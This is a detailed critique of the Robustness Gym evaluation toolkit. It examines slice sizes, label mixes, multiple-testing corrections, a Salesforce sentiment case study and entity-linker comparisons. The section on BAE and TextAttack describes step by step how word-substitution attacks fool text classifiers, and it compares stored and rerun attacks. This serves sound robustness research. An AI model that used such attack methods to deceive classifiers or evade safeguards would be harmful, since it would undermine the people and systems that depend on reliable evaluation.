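Suppose the model classified 93% of entailments, 87% of neutral pairs and 93% of contradictions correctly in every slice. These figures are invented, but they give 91.0% accuracy on the whole dataset, almost exactly what the report shows. In the slice with prepositions of time, 61% of the pairs are neutral, and the same figures give 89.3%. The model actually scored 87.7% there, so under these assumptions about half of the shortfall would come from the surplus of neutral pairs rather than the prepositions of time.

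The report has no column for the actual accuracy on each label, which would remove the guesswork. The F1 column helps a little because it seems to weight the labels equally, but precision still depends on how common each label is. This problem mostly doesn't affect transformations, because they edit the same pairs and keep the labels, so their true label shares are all 34/33/33.

Comparing two models on one of these slices also avoids the problem, but 39 negated premises are too few to distinguish models unless they perform very differently.

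### A first look for a beginner

Goel and colleagues designed the Standard Report for someone new to the field who doesn't know which slices to choose. In their scenario, this user generates the report, learns that the model is vulnerable to typing mistakes, and sends the PDF to colleagues so they can plan further misspelling tests together.

The report works well for that purpose. Typing errors lower the score by about 25 points, and sampling error on either score is a point or less. Neither the missing pairs nor the mix of labels could account for the drop. Each row also cites the research behind its test, so the user can read further.

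The small slices are less useful to this reader. The report prints their sizes, so an experienced tester can work out the confidence intervals in a few minutes, but the bar for 39 pairs looks as reliable as the bar for 9,840. Goel and colleagues advise beginning with large slices, yet their Standard Report gives a beginner large and small ones together. An interval beside each score would be easy to add. Without one, the user may spend a week working on negated premises because of eight wrong answers.

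## Case 2: adversarial attacks stored as fixed test sets

The table above omits BAE, the report's only adversarial attack. BERT scored 80.3% on it, about 10 points below its score on ordinary SNLI pairs. An attack targets one particular model, so how to interpret the 80.3% depends on which model BAE targeted.

### How BAE finds its words

BERT learned English partly by guessing hidden words, so it can suggest words for a gap in any sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, used these suggestions to attack text classifiers. Their attack goes through a sentence as follows:

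1. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the attacked model's confidence in the correct label falls. The bigger the fall, the more important the word.
2. It hides the most important word and takes BERT's 50 likeliest suggestions for the gap.
3. It discards suggestions that are a different part of speech from the original word, or that make the new sentence too unlike the old one. A separate program, the Universal Sentence Encoder, scores the similarity, and the cutoff is 0.8 on a scale that ends at 1.
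4. It tries the remaining words on the attacked model. If any of them produces a wrong answer, the attack returns the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original. Otherwise it keeps the word that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next most important word.

The attack fails if it runs out of words to try. It needs the similarity check because BERT suggests words based only on how well they fit the sentence. In "the food was good", BERT might suggest replacing "good" with "bad", which is grammatical but reverses the meaning.

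Robustness Gym gets BAE from TextAttack, which divides every attack into a goal, constraints, a transformation and a search method. Morris and colleagues point out that new attacks often change only one or two of these parts:

| Attack | Goal | Constraints | Transformation | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Any wrong label | Similar sentence, same part of speech | BERT's suggestions for a hidden word | Most important words first |
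| TextFooler | Any wrong label | Similar word, similar sentence, same part of speech | Near-synonyms | Most important words first |
| Genetic attack | Any wrong label | Similar word, fluent sentence, limited share of words changed | Near-synonyms | Genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best ones |
| DeepWordBug | Any wrong label, or a chosen one | Limited number of characters changed | Inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced letters | Most important words first |

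One attack name can cover several tests. Garg and Ramakrishnan describe four versions of BAE, some of which insert words as well as replacing them. TextAttack's BAE recipe only replaces words, according to *Attack Recipes API*, the documentation page for its ready-made attacks. On Amazon reviews, replacement alone cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 96% to 36%, and replacement followed by insertion cut it to 14%.

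### Where the 2,920 pairs came from

The BAE slice has about 2,920 pairs, fewer than a third of the 9,840 in the SNLI row. Goel and colleagues don't explain how they chose them in either version of their paper. The shares of each label give some clues:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, true labels | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| BAE slice, true labels | 13% | 58% | 29% |
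| BAE slice, model's answers | 12% | 48% | 40% |

In a random sample of this size, the share of neutral pairs would rarely be more than two points from 33%, so something about the procedure favored neutral pairs. The slice also can't consist only of successful attacks on the BERT model in the report, because that model would then have scored zero.

The most likely explanation is that Goel and colleagues attacked a different model and kept only the pairs on which the attack worked. BAE returns no text when it fails, so a program that saved its output would leave out the failed attacks. This would explain the slice's small size, the high score and, if attacks succeed most often on neutral pairs, the odd mix of labels. But this is a guess, and the slice could include some failed attacks.

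Without the rule used to select the pairs, the 10-point drop has no proper baseline. With the invented per-label accuracies from the previous case (93%, 87% and 93%), the surplus of neutral pairs would lower the score by only about a point and a half. The selection could have a larger effect. BERT might have scored 95% on the pairs before the edits if the attack started from ones that another model had got right, since those were probably easier than average, or 85% if the attack succeeded mostly on borderline pairs. The tester can calculate the baseline from BERT's predictions on the original 2,920 pairs, which were already made for the SNLI row.

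### Stored texts and rerun attacks

Robustness Gym needs a model to build an attack, so a tester comparing two models can either attack one, save the resulting texts and test both models on them, or run the attack separately on each.

Write *T*_A(*x*) for the text that the attack returns when it starts from *x* and attacks model A. On *n* texts with labels *y*ᵢ, model B's score on the saved texts is

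(1/*n*) Σᵢ [ B(*T*_A(*x*ᵢ)) = *y*ᵢ ],

where the bracket is 1 if B's answer is correct and 0 if not. This measures transfer, meaning how well texts made to fool one model fool another. Rerunning the attack replaces *T*_A with *T*_B, so B faces texts made to fool B.

An invented example shows that the two procedures can rank two models differently. Five positive reviews contain the word "great", which the attack can replace with "terrific" or "superb". Both models label all five original reviews correctly. The table shows which replacement makes each model mislabel a review.

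| Review | Fools model A | Fools model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | terrific | superb |
| 2 | terrific | superb |
| 3 | terrific | terrific |
| 4 | neither | superb |
| 5 | neither | neither |

When an attack fails, the tester keeps the original review. An attack on A therefore saves "terrific" versions of reviews 1 to 3 and leaves reviews 4 and 5 alone. Model B gets only review 3 wrong. The full results are:

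| Procedure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts saved from an attack on A | 40% | 80% |
| Texts saved from an attack on B | 80% | 20% |
| Attack rerun on each model | 40% | 20% |

Model B looks twice as robust as A on the first set of texts and half as robust when the tester reruns the attack, because each model does well on the texts made for the other. Testing both models on the same sentences is normally the safest way to compare them, but here the choice of sentences favors one model. Texts from an attack on a third model would remove the obvious bias, though they might still favor whichever model resembles the third one least.

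Whether to rerun an attack or store its texts depends on the purpose. Somebody who runs a spam filter should rerun the attack, because a spammer will probe the filter in use. A team that wants a shared test set has good reason to store texts, partly because scoring them takes far fewer queries. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, counted the queries that attacks made to a BERT model on film reviews. TextFooler's search averaged 77 queries per text, and a genetic algorithm averaged 3,226. At those rates, attacking all 9,840 SNLI pairs would take about 760,000 queries with TextFooler's search or 32 million with the genetic algorithm, compared with 9,840 to score a stored set. Researchers who test image models have tried to resolve this choice by agreeing on one attack to rerun against every model.

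### Edits that change the right answer

Both procedures assume that the edited text keeps its label. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) claimed in *Is BERT Really Robust?* that their attack, TextFooler, preserved the meaning, the grammar and the label a person would give. Morris and colleagues checked the meaning and grammar on film and business reviews. In one case, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack.

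They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the edits preserved the meaning, and proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors after the edit than before in half of TextFooler's texts. People shown a mix of real and edited film reviews could tell which was which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

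The team then used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum similarity between whole sentences at 0.98, and rejected any edit that introduced a grammatical error. TextFooler's search stayed the same. The attack now succeeded far less often against BERT:

| Dataset | Original constraints | Stricter constraints |
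|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (single sentences from film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (inference, more varied sources) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

People rated the new texts 4.06, 3.94 and 4.18 on the three review datasets. They didn't rate the two inference datasets, so the SNLI figure depends on thresholds chosen for reviews. The strict thresholds presumably also reject some harmless edits, so neither 7.2% nor 94.5% is BERT's true failure rate. Most of the change came from the word similarity constraint. Removing only that constraint raised the attack success rate on SNLI to 69.8%.

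BAE's human evaluation helps interpret the 80.3%. Garg and Ramakrishnan asked three annotators to label the sentiment of original reviews and successful attacks from three sentiment datasets. The annotators matched the dataset's label on 90.3% to 95.7% of the originals but only 84.3% to 85.2% of the texts with replaced words, a drop of 6 to 10.5 points. BERT's accuracy dropped by 10.6 points in the Robustness Report. The figures aren't exactly comparable, because the tasks differ and the annotators saw only successful attacks. Still, a drop of this size on BAE's texts is weak evidence that the model reads worse than a person.

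The similarity program is not a reliable check. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that it rated their replace-and-insert texts closer to the originals than their replace-only texts, but the annotators found the replace-and-insert texts less natural and mislabeled them more often.

An attack makes the problem worse because it searches for edits that change the model's answer, and edits that change the correct answer are likely to do that. If "bad" passes the similarity check, a model that reads the sentence correctly will switch from positive to negative, and this will count as a successful attack. A model that ignores the word will keep its old answer and be scored as robust. Loose constraints therefore add noise and also penalize accurate reading.

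In inference, changing a single word can change the correct label. One SNLI premise describes two smiling men, and the hypothesis that they are laughing at some cats is neutral. If "laughing" is replaced with "frowning", the premise contradicts the hypothesis. On the BAE slice, BERT predicted "contradiction" 11 points more often than it appears in the stored labels and "neutral" 10 points less often, and some of the predictions that disagreed with the stored labels may have been right.

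Random edits don't seek out damage, but they can still cause it. Easy Data Augmentation deletes words at random, and one of them could be "not". A simple limit helps here: if edits change the true label of a share *e* of the texts, correcting the labels can move the model's accuracy by at most *e* in either direction. To explain a row's whole drop from 90.9%, changed labels would have to make up at least this share of it:

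| Slice | Accuracy | Changed labels needed to explain the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Easy Data Augmentation | 82.3% | 8.6% |
| BAE | 80.3% | 10.6% |
| Synonym substitution | 75.4% | 15.5% |
| Keyboard errors | 65.8% | 25.1% |

(The BAE figure assumes that BERT would have scored 90.9% on the original versions of those pairs.) Typing errors rarely turn one word into another, so this objection hardly affects the drop for keyboard errors. The drops for Easy Data Augmentation and BAE are the most doubtful. Goel and colleagues list human label checks among the possible ways to build slices, but they don't mention one for any row of the report.

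### AdvGLUE, a stored set with human checks

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lists Robustness Gym among the toolkits that don't guarantee the quality of their edits. It cites a study in which as few as 65.5% of the texts an attack produced were valid. Its alternative, AdvGLUE, is a fixed set of attacked texts for five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests.

They applied 14 attack methods, including word swaps, rewritten sentences and examples written by people. The automatic word-level attacks targeted three models: BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of RoBERTa models. They kept a text only if all three models misclassified it, and dropped word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words. Five annotators then labeled the texts, and at least four chose the original label for only about 10% of the generated texts.

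The other 90% were "invalid or ambiguous", a broader category than "wrong". Four votes out of five is a demanding standard, and some unedited texts would fail it. The requirement to fool three models probably also raised the share of changed labels, since three good models are likely to agree when an edit really has changed the answer. The 90% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to random edits, or even to a single run of BAE, but it does show that an unchecked attack set can consist mostly of examples that shouldn't be scored.

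The 4,978 texts that remained were still hard. ELECTRA, a strong model of the time, averaged 93.16 on ordinary GLUE and 41.69 on AdvGLUE. Because human annotators confirmed the labels, this drop is much better evidence of weakness than the BAE row.

AdvGLUE still has the problem shown in the five-review example. The three attacked models got every word-level text wrong by construction, so comparing one of them with ELECTRA would favor ELECTRA. Some of its subsets are also small. The 304 texts for one inference task, RTE, cover seven kinds of edit with 23 to 88 texts each, similar in size to the set of 39 negated premises in the Robustness Report.

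### What a shared recipe fixes

A defender of Robustness Gym could reply that careless attacks came before the toolkit, and that one interface at least lets everybody run the same recipe with the same constraints. There is good evidence that this helps. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than had been reported for the genetic attack, which suggested that TextFooler had the better search. Morris and colleagues used TextAttack to run both searches under identical constraints on 1,000 film-review sentences, and the genetic algorithm succeeded more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% with loose constraints and by 12.0% to 10.6% with strict ones. The second gap could be chance, but neither result supports the idea that TextFooler had the better search. Its higher reported success rate had come from accepting looser synonyms.

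That experiment compared attacks on one model. Comparing models is harder, because a shared recipe also shares its flaws, and loose constraints don't harm every model equally. The choice of recipe can also reverse the result. In the TextAttack paper, Morris and colleagues trained a small sentiment model in the ordinary way, and then trained another copy on texts from TextFooler. They reran several attacks on each and reported the accuracy that remained:

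| Training | No attack | TextFooler | BAE | Typing-error attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3% | 2.2% | 25.5% | 59.0% |
| On TextFooler's texts | 61.9% | 29.6% | 39.4% | 52.6% |

The second model looks better on the BAE column, but the first, ordinary model looks better on the typing-error column. The ranking on typing errors also depends on the measure. The attack fooled the ordinary model on 24% of the texts it had got right and the second model on 15%, so the second model is more robust by success rate, although its accuracy is lower. Robustness Gym's reports use accuracy, while many papers on attacks use success rate.

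Goel and colleagues also don't say whether a slice's provenance record names the attacked model or whether failed attacks stay in the slice. A reader needs both facts to interpret the BAE row, and recording them would be easy. Checking labels takes more work, but a sample is enough for a first estimate. If about 10% of the labels in the BAE slice had changed, a careful reader could estimate that share to within about four points by checking 200 random pairs. That would show whether BERT's errors, rather than changed labels, caused most of the 10.6-point drop.

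## Case 3: a three-hour test of Salesforce's sentiment system

Goel and colleagues also tried the toolkit on a commercial product, the Einstein sentiment system, which Salesforce sells as part of its cloud services. In a three-hour video call, they worked with one member of the team that built it. Guiding that person remotely was difficult, so one researcher shared their screen and ran all the experiments on a MacBook Pro without a graphics processor. The team member supplied the evaluation data. The researchers couldn't run the model themselves, but they could submit texts and get its predictions.

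In a questionnaire before the call, the team member said the team mostly tested on a private validation set, which included some texts from outside the training distribution. Their main worry was bias against identity groups.

### What they found

The testing went in this order:

| Step | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Texts containing any of nine identity-related words | No drop below the model's average |
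| 2 | Texts containing words tied to particular topics | Drops of up to 18% on some topics |
| 3 | Four transformations that imitate typing errors or paraphrase the text | A drop of 6% |
| 4 | An open-source sentiment dataset | A drop of 5% |

Goel and colleagues don't name the measure of performance, or say whether the drops are relative or in percentage points. If the model was 90% accurate, a relative drop of 18% would be about 16 points. They write "18%+" in the abstract but "up to 18%" in the body.

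The first result matters most to the team, but it is weak evidence that the model is unbiased. If the model were usually 90% accurate but only 84% accurate on texts with a particular identity word, a standard test on 100 such texts would detect the drop only slightly more than half the time. Equal accuracy can also hide bias. A model might be equally accurate on texts about two religions, but wrongly call texts about one negative and texts about the other positive. Swapping one identity word for another in the same sentence would test for such bias more directly.

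Chance is less of a worry for the transformations, which presumably edited the whole evaluation set.

### Twelve drops among 172 subpopulations

The session covered 172 subpopulations, four transformations and one outside dataset. Goel and colleagues report that performance "degraded significantly" on 12 of the subpopulations. They don't give the size of any slice or say which statistical test they used, if any.

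Statisticians usually judge a drop by its p-value, the probability of seeing a drop at least that large if the slice were no harder than the rest of the data. Testing at the 5% level means calling a drop significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so about one in 20 slices that are no harder will be flagged by chance. If the model were equally good on all 172 subpopulations, the tests would still flag about 172 × 0.05 = 8.6 of them on average.

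Twelve is not far above 8.6, but whether it is surprising depends on the test:

| Test | Drops expected by chance | Probability of 12 or more by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% level, looking only for drops | 8.6 | 15% |
| 5% level, looking for gaps in either direction | 4.3 | 0.14% |
| 1% level, looking only for drops | 1.7 | Less than one in a million |

Chance alone could easily explain the result in the first row. In the second row, half of the false alarms would be slices on which the model did unusually well, so 12 drops would be strong evidence that some topics really were harder, although perhaps a third of the 12 would still be false alarms. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, but topic slices can share texts, since a message about football may also mention television, which makes a cluster of false alarms more likely.

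Dror, Baumer and colleagues had already warned NLP researchers about this in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017). They criticized papers that counted the datasets on which a new algorithm significantly beat an old one. They pointed out that 100 independent tests where no real difference exists produce five false positives on average, and at least one 99.4% of the time.

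The 18% drop has a related problem. It is the worst of 172 results, and a small slice can score badly by luck, as the 39 negated premises in the BERT report did. Suppose the model was 90% accurate on every topic and each slice held 25 texts. Any one slice would have less than a 1% chance of scoring 72% or lower, but at least one of the 172 would do so about 81% of the time. An 18-point drop on some topic would then be normal even for a model with no weak topics. With 100 texts in each slice, a drop that large would almost never happen by chance. Whether the 18% drop is evidence of a real weakness therefore depends on the slice sizes.

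Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) show in *Measurement Under Selection* how much a gap in error rate can shrink on new data. They tested Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 on 115 questions from the LongBench v2 benchmark and looked for question properties associated with more or fewer errors. Of 34 candidate properties, 20 showed a gap of at least 10 points on the first part of the data, but only one of the 20 passed an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. That property was a high density of named phrases, and the model's error rate was 36 points lower on questions that had it. On the held-out questions, the gap was 5 points.

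### Correcting for many tests

The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 172 slices, a drop would need a p-value below 0.05/172, or about 0.00029, to be flagged. This keeps the probability of even one false alarm at 5% or less. Holm's version applies that cutoff to the smallest p-value, 0.05/171 to the next smallest, and so on until a p-value misses its cutoff. It gives the same guarantee and flags at least as many slices as Bonferroni.

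The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices. The tester sorts the *L* p-values from smallest to largest, picks an acceptable share *q*, and finds the largest rank *r* for which

*p*₍ᵣ₎ ≤ *qr*/*L*.

The procedure then flags the first *r* slices. With *q* = 10% and 172 slices, all 12 of the Salesforce drops would be flagged if their largest p-value was at most 0.1 × 12/172, or about 0.007.

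The next table applies these cutoffs to three invented slices, for a model that is 90% accurate overall:

| Texts in slice | Accuracy on slice | p-value | Below 0.05? | Below 0.007? | Below 0.00029? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 72% | 0.0095 | Yes | No | No |
| 50 | 72% | 0.000285 | Yes | Yes | Yes, barely |
| 100 | 84% | 0.040 | Yes | No | No |

Benjamini–Hochberg is probably the better choice for a team looking for weaknesses. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, recommend it for flagging groups on which a model does badly, because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false assurance that the model performs well. If a topic is flagged falsely, someone spends an afternoon reading misclassified texts.

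Both methods assume that the tester knows the total number of tests, which is awkward for Robustness Gym because its users are supposed to choose each test based on the last one. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) had already dealt with this problem in a tool called Slice Finder. The tool starts with a fixed budget for false alarms and adds to it whenever a test finds something, so the tester doesn't have to set the number of tests in advance. It stakes the whole budget on each test, on the assumption that many of the real weaknesses will turn up early. It also compares each slice with the rest of the data and requires the gap to reach a minimum size, because even a trivial gap can be statistically significant on a very large slice.

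The simplest alternative is to split the evaluation data, search for bad topics in one half and check them on the other. This reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real weakness, and no correction can make up for slices that are too small. In a simulation with the sample sizes of the LongBench test, Repantis and colleagues found that their two-stage procedure confirmed a real gap of 10 points only 1.5% of the time. The gap had to be 46 or 47 points for the procedure to confirm it about 80% of the time.

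All of this was possible even though the model was private. Meval, a toolbox that Sutariya and Petersen (2025) designed for medical imaging, needs only a table of predictions, correct answers and information about each example. It prints a confidence interval beside every group's score, lets the user exclude groups below a chosen size, and applies Holm's correction. In one of their case studies, as in the BERT report, the mix of labels differed between slices. A skin lesion classifier's accuracy differed significantly between groups of patients, apparently because malignant lesions were more common in some groups. A measure that doesn't depend on how common they are showed no significant difference. Comparing accuracy across topics could mislead in the same way, since texts that mention refunds, for example, are probably mostly complaints.

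### The questionnaires

Before the session, the team member gave 4 out of 5 to the statement that they would like to test their model's robustness more thoroughly, and 5 out of 5 to the statement that they would benefit from a library for doing so. Afterward, they rated Robustness Gym 5 out of 5 for both ease of use and how likely they were to adopt it.

These ratings come from one person, although Goel and colleagues sometimes attribute them to "the team". The rater worked for Salesforce, whose researchers had helped to build the toolkit, and reported the ratings to those researchers. The rater also hadn't run the code, so the score for ease of use reflects how easy the toolkit looked when one of its developers was using it.

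People tend to be polite about a product in front of its maker. *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) reports that in 450 interviews in Bangalore, respondents were about 2.5 times more likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it. The figure may not carry over to a software team judging a colleague's tool, but the effect probably wouldn't disappear entirely.

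The ratings of the four idioms are harder to explain. The team member gave subpopulations and adversarial attacks 5 out of 5, transformations 4 and evaluation sets 3. According to the paper's appendix, the team was very happy to be able to find vulnerabilities with attacks and fix them with augmentation, which means training on edited texts. But the study as described included no attacks. Attacks would also have been impractical, because they need many predictions for each text and the researchers had to get every prediction through the Salesforce team. Nobody fixed the model either, because Goel and colleagues couldn't train it and could only recommend augmentation. Perhaps the team member thought of the typing errors as attacks, or was rating features they had only heard about. Either way, the 5 for attacks isn't evidence that attacks were useful in this session.

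VentureBeat reported drops on 16 slices, where the paper has 12. The 16 probably included the four transformations, all of which lowered performance. The article also called the tested company only a "major technology company", so readers couldn't tell that the model came from the employer of the researcher it quoted.

It is difficult to check whether the promise to adopt the toolkit was kept. *Einstein Evaluation Store*, a post by Deliu on Salesforce's engineering blog, describes an in-house Python library for testing models, with an interface based on Jest, a JavaScript testing tool. The library covers robustness, fairness and security. The post doesn't mention Robustness Gym, but this is only weak evidence against adoption, since the sentiment team could have used both.

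### A slice a minute, and nobody to compare with

The session produced 177 slices in 180 minutes, or about one a minute. For comparison, Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours using CheckList with the team behind Microsoft's commercial sentiment service, and that team came up with roughly 30 tests. (Ribeiro worked for Microsoft, so that study had a similar conflict of interest.)

The two rates measure different kinds of work. In Robustness Gym, a line or two of code turns a list of topic words into a list of subpopulations, which can all reuse the same predictions. The Microsoft team had to think of behaviors worth testing, such as whether the model understood sentiment in a hashtag with no spaces between its words. Still, the Salesforce session is good evidence that the shared interface saves time. In one afternoon, a laptop was enough to run three idioms on an unfamiliar model and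 collect the results in one report that the team member could share with colleagues.

The same speed makes false alarms more likely. At the 5% level, a tester who writes 30 tests by hand can expect one or two false alarms. With a word list, the same tester can run 172 tests and may not notice that the expected number has risen to nearly nine.

The case provides no evidence about whether the toolkit makes results more comparable. The data and the model were private, and Goel and colleagues published neither the topic words nor the name of the open-source dataset, so another company can't run its own sentiment system on the same slices. Rerunning the saved TestBench would have given a sound comparison between successive versions of Salesforce's model, but only people inside the company could have done this.

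## Case 4: commercial and academic entity linkers compared

Goel and colleagues next tested systems for named entity linking, the task of matching each name in a text to the right entry in a reference source, here Wikipedia. In their example, "She drove a Lincoln to Lincoln," the first Lincoln is the car company and the second is the city in Nebraska. For this analysis they used public text instead of private data, and they named the systems they tested.

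Linking goes further than named entity recognition, which finds names and labels them as people, places or organizations. A recognizer might mark the second Lincoln as a place, but wouldn't identify which of the many places called Lincoln it is. A linker typically finds the mentions, lists candidate entries for each, and chooses between them using the rest of the sentence. Any of these steps can go wrong.

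### Systems, data and slices

Google's Cloud Natural Language, Microsoft's Text Analytics and Amazon's Comprehend were paid services. The other three systems were academic. *Bootleg* (Orr, Leszczynski and colleagues, 2020) describes a linker designed for entities that rarely appear in its training data. The linker combines the text with databases of facts, which might record that Lincoln, Illinois, is connected to Logan County. *REL* (Van Hulst, Hasibi and colleagues, 2020) presents an open-source linker assembled from existing neural components. WAT, from 2014, extends an older linker called TagMe. Goel and colleagues also included a baseline, POP, which ignores the sentence and picks the most popular entry from Bootleg's list of candidates.

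Amazon's service only recognizes names, so Goel and colleagues added a simple string-matching rule to find a Wikipedia entry for each one. The "Amazon" scores therefore measure Amazon's name recognition combined with this added rule.

The first dataset held 100,000 mentions from 37,492 Wikipedia sentences, with the links that Wikipedia's editors had inserted as the correct answers. Editors link only some of the names in an article, so a correct link can be missing from the answer key. Goel and colleagues therefore measured only recall:

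recall = mentions linked correctly / mentions in the answer key.

Recall doesn't penalize a system for adding wrong links elsewhere in the sentence, which favors systems that link freely over cautious ones.

The second dataset was test-b, the test portion of AIDA, a standard benchmark of 1990s news articles. Its annotators labeled names much more thoroughly, so Goel and colleagues could use F1, which also penalizes wrong links. They report macro-F1, an average of separate F1 scores, but don't say whether they averaged over sentences or something else.

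They sorted the Wikipedia mentions by how often the correct entity appears in Wikipedia, following Orr and colleagues. In the Bootleg paper, "head" entities occur more than 1,000 times in the training data, "torso" entities 11 to 1,000 times, and "tail" entities 10 times or fewer. "Toe" entities are the part of the tail that almost never appears. Within each group they made five slices according to the clues that a linker could use. Goel, Orr and colleagues (2021), in *Goodwill Hunting*, a follow-up paper, give an example of each:

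| Slice | What the mentions have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| kg-relation | The entity is related to another one in the sentence | An album called "Mudface", in a sentence that names the artist |
| share-1-type | Three entities in a row are of the same type | "Mark Allen" in a list of triathletes, not the DJ of that name |
| strong-affordance | Other words suggest the type of entity | "Aberdeen" near "league" and "win", meaning the football club |
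| one-of-the-two | Two candidates are about equally popular | Two silent films called "The Deep Purple" |
| unpopular | A different candidate is at least five times more popular | "France" meaning the football team, not the country |

### The Wikipedia results

The follow-up paper prints the scores behind both reports. These are the recall figures, in percent:

| System | All | Head | Torso | Tail | Toe |
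|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootleg | 78.7 | 85.1 | 77.2 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| WAT | 69.2 | 83.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 36.7 |
| Microsoft | 66.8 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 55.1 | 50.8 |
| REL | 51.2 | 71.6 | 44.3 | 23.6 | 18.0 |
| Amazon plus string matching | 49.9 | 64.9 | 44.4 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Google | 49.2 | 73.3 | 40.4 | 21.6 | 15.6 |
| Mentions | 49,500 | 15,500 | 30,000 | 4,040 | 128 |

Bootleg is 12 points ahead of Microsoft, and Microsoft is more than 16 points ahead of the other two services. Google does about as well as Microsoft on head entities but scores more than 50 points lower on tail entities than on head entities. These gaps are too large, on slices this large, to be sampling error.

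Some of the written conclusions don't match the table. Both papers call Microsoft the "next best system" after Bootleg, but WAT is second, 9.5 points behind Bootleg. The claim that commercial systems trail academic ones by more than 10 points holds for the best and the average system of each kind, but the academic system REL is almost 16 points behind Microsoft. Amazon's name finder with a string-matching rule scores slightly higher than Google's linking service, which suggests that the rule worked fairly well or that Google's service added links sparingly.

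The ranking of Microsoft and WAT depends on the mix of entities. WAT leads by 10 points on the head, ties on the torso and trails by 9 on the tail. Only 8% of these mentions are in the tail, so WAT scores higher overall. A company whose users mostly ask about obscure people and places would do better with Microsoft.

The report also covers only 49,500 mentions, although Goel and colleagues describe a dataset of 100,000. Filtering like that in the Bootleg paper may explain the difference. Orr and colleagues dropped mentions with only one candidate, since any system that looked them up would be right, and the roughly 1% of mentions whose correct entry was missing from Bootleg's candidate list. If Goel and colleagues applied the same filter, the test is harder than ordinary text, and Bootleg always had the right answer among its options.

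### Slices designed by a competitor's authors

Christopher Ré co-wrote both the Bootleg and Robustness Gym papers, and Bootleg's lead author, Laurel Orr, joined the follow-up. Goel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Bootleg's consistency may partly result from using slices from the Bootleg paper. The first three slices in the list of clues match reasoning patterns that Orr and colleagues designed Bootleg to learn.

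The published scores allow a rough check on this. If those slices favored Bootleg, its lead should be larger on them than on the group as a whole. Here are the torso mentions, the largest group:

| Torso slice | Mentions | Bootleg | Microsoft | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30,000 | 77.2 | 65.1 | 12.1 |
| kg-relation | 6,230 | 86.9 | 77.5 | 9.4 |
| share-1-type | 2,780 | 88.2 | 77.4 | 10.8 |
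| strong-affordance | 24,400 | 78.5 | 66.2 | 12.3 |
| one-of-the-two | 2,130 | 80.6 | 66.5 | 14.1 |
| unpopular | 3,510 | 61.7 | 45.4 | 16.3 |

Bootleg leads by 12 points on all the mentions together, so its advantage doesn't come from including the three slices modeled on its patterns. On those slices, its lead is about the same as usual or smaller. This isn't so surprising for strong-affordance, which contains four-fifths of the group. The lead is bigger on unpopular entities, and it reaches almost 30 points on the 650 unpopular mentions in the head group.

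The slices the designers left out may matter more. Orr and colleagues had already published a list of Bootleg's weaknesses. It struggles with names that contain numbers, and entries with a year in the title made up 25% of its errors on the tail. It also sometimes fails when the text contains an entry's exact title, which was true of 28% of the cases where a plainer BERT-based linker was right and Bootleg was wrong. The report has no slice for either weakness, though a rival would have made both.

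The test data also favors Bootleg, which learned from the same kind of Wikipedia sentences, with editors' links as the answers. It is unclear from either paper whether Bootleg had already seen the test sentences. In their own Wikipedia tests, Orr and colleagues gave Bootleg the position of every mention, so it only had to choose the entry. Google's and Microsoft's services take raw text and have to find the names first. If Goel and colleagues also gave Bootleg the positions, part of the 12-point gap comes from a step that Bootleg skipped.

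AIDA is more neutral ground, because the text is news and the slices don't come from the Bootleg paper. Bootleg's lead over Microsoft there is still 11.3 points, but its lead over WAT shrinks from 9.5 to 1.3. The measures differ, so the two leads aren't strictly comparable, but the result supports the finding about Microsoft better than the one about WAT. (REL is absent from the AIDA report because its developers trained it on AIDA.)

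*High-Throughput and Language-Agnostic Entity Disambiguation and Linking on User Generated Data* (2017) had already reported that its own linker, Lithium EDL, correctly linked at least 75% more entities than Google's service. Goel and colleagues' claim to have made the first study of commercial and academic linkers therefore needs some qualification, although their study covered more systems and broke the scores down much further.

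### Capital letters on AIDA

On AIDA, Goel and colleagues compared sentences in which every labeled name was capitalized with sentences in which none was. The scores are macro-F1:

| System | All sentences | All names capitalized | No names capitalized | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootleg | 66.0 | 68.2 | 62.0 | −6.2 |
| WAT | 64.7 | 63.2 | 67.7 | +4.5 |
| POP | 56.4 | 56.1 | 56.3 | +0.2 |
| Microsoft | 54.7 | 66.0 | 35.7 | −30.3 |
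| Amazon plus string matching | 52.5 | 54.6 | 49.6 | −5.0 |
| Google | 48.5 | 54.1 | 38.2 | −15.9 |
| Sentences | 2,460 | 1,400 | 909 | |

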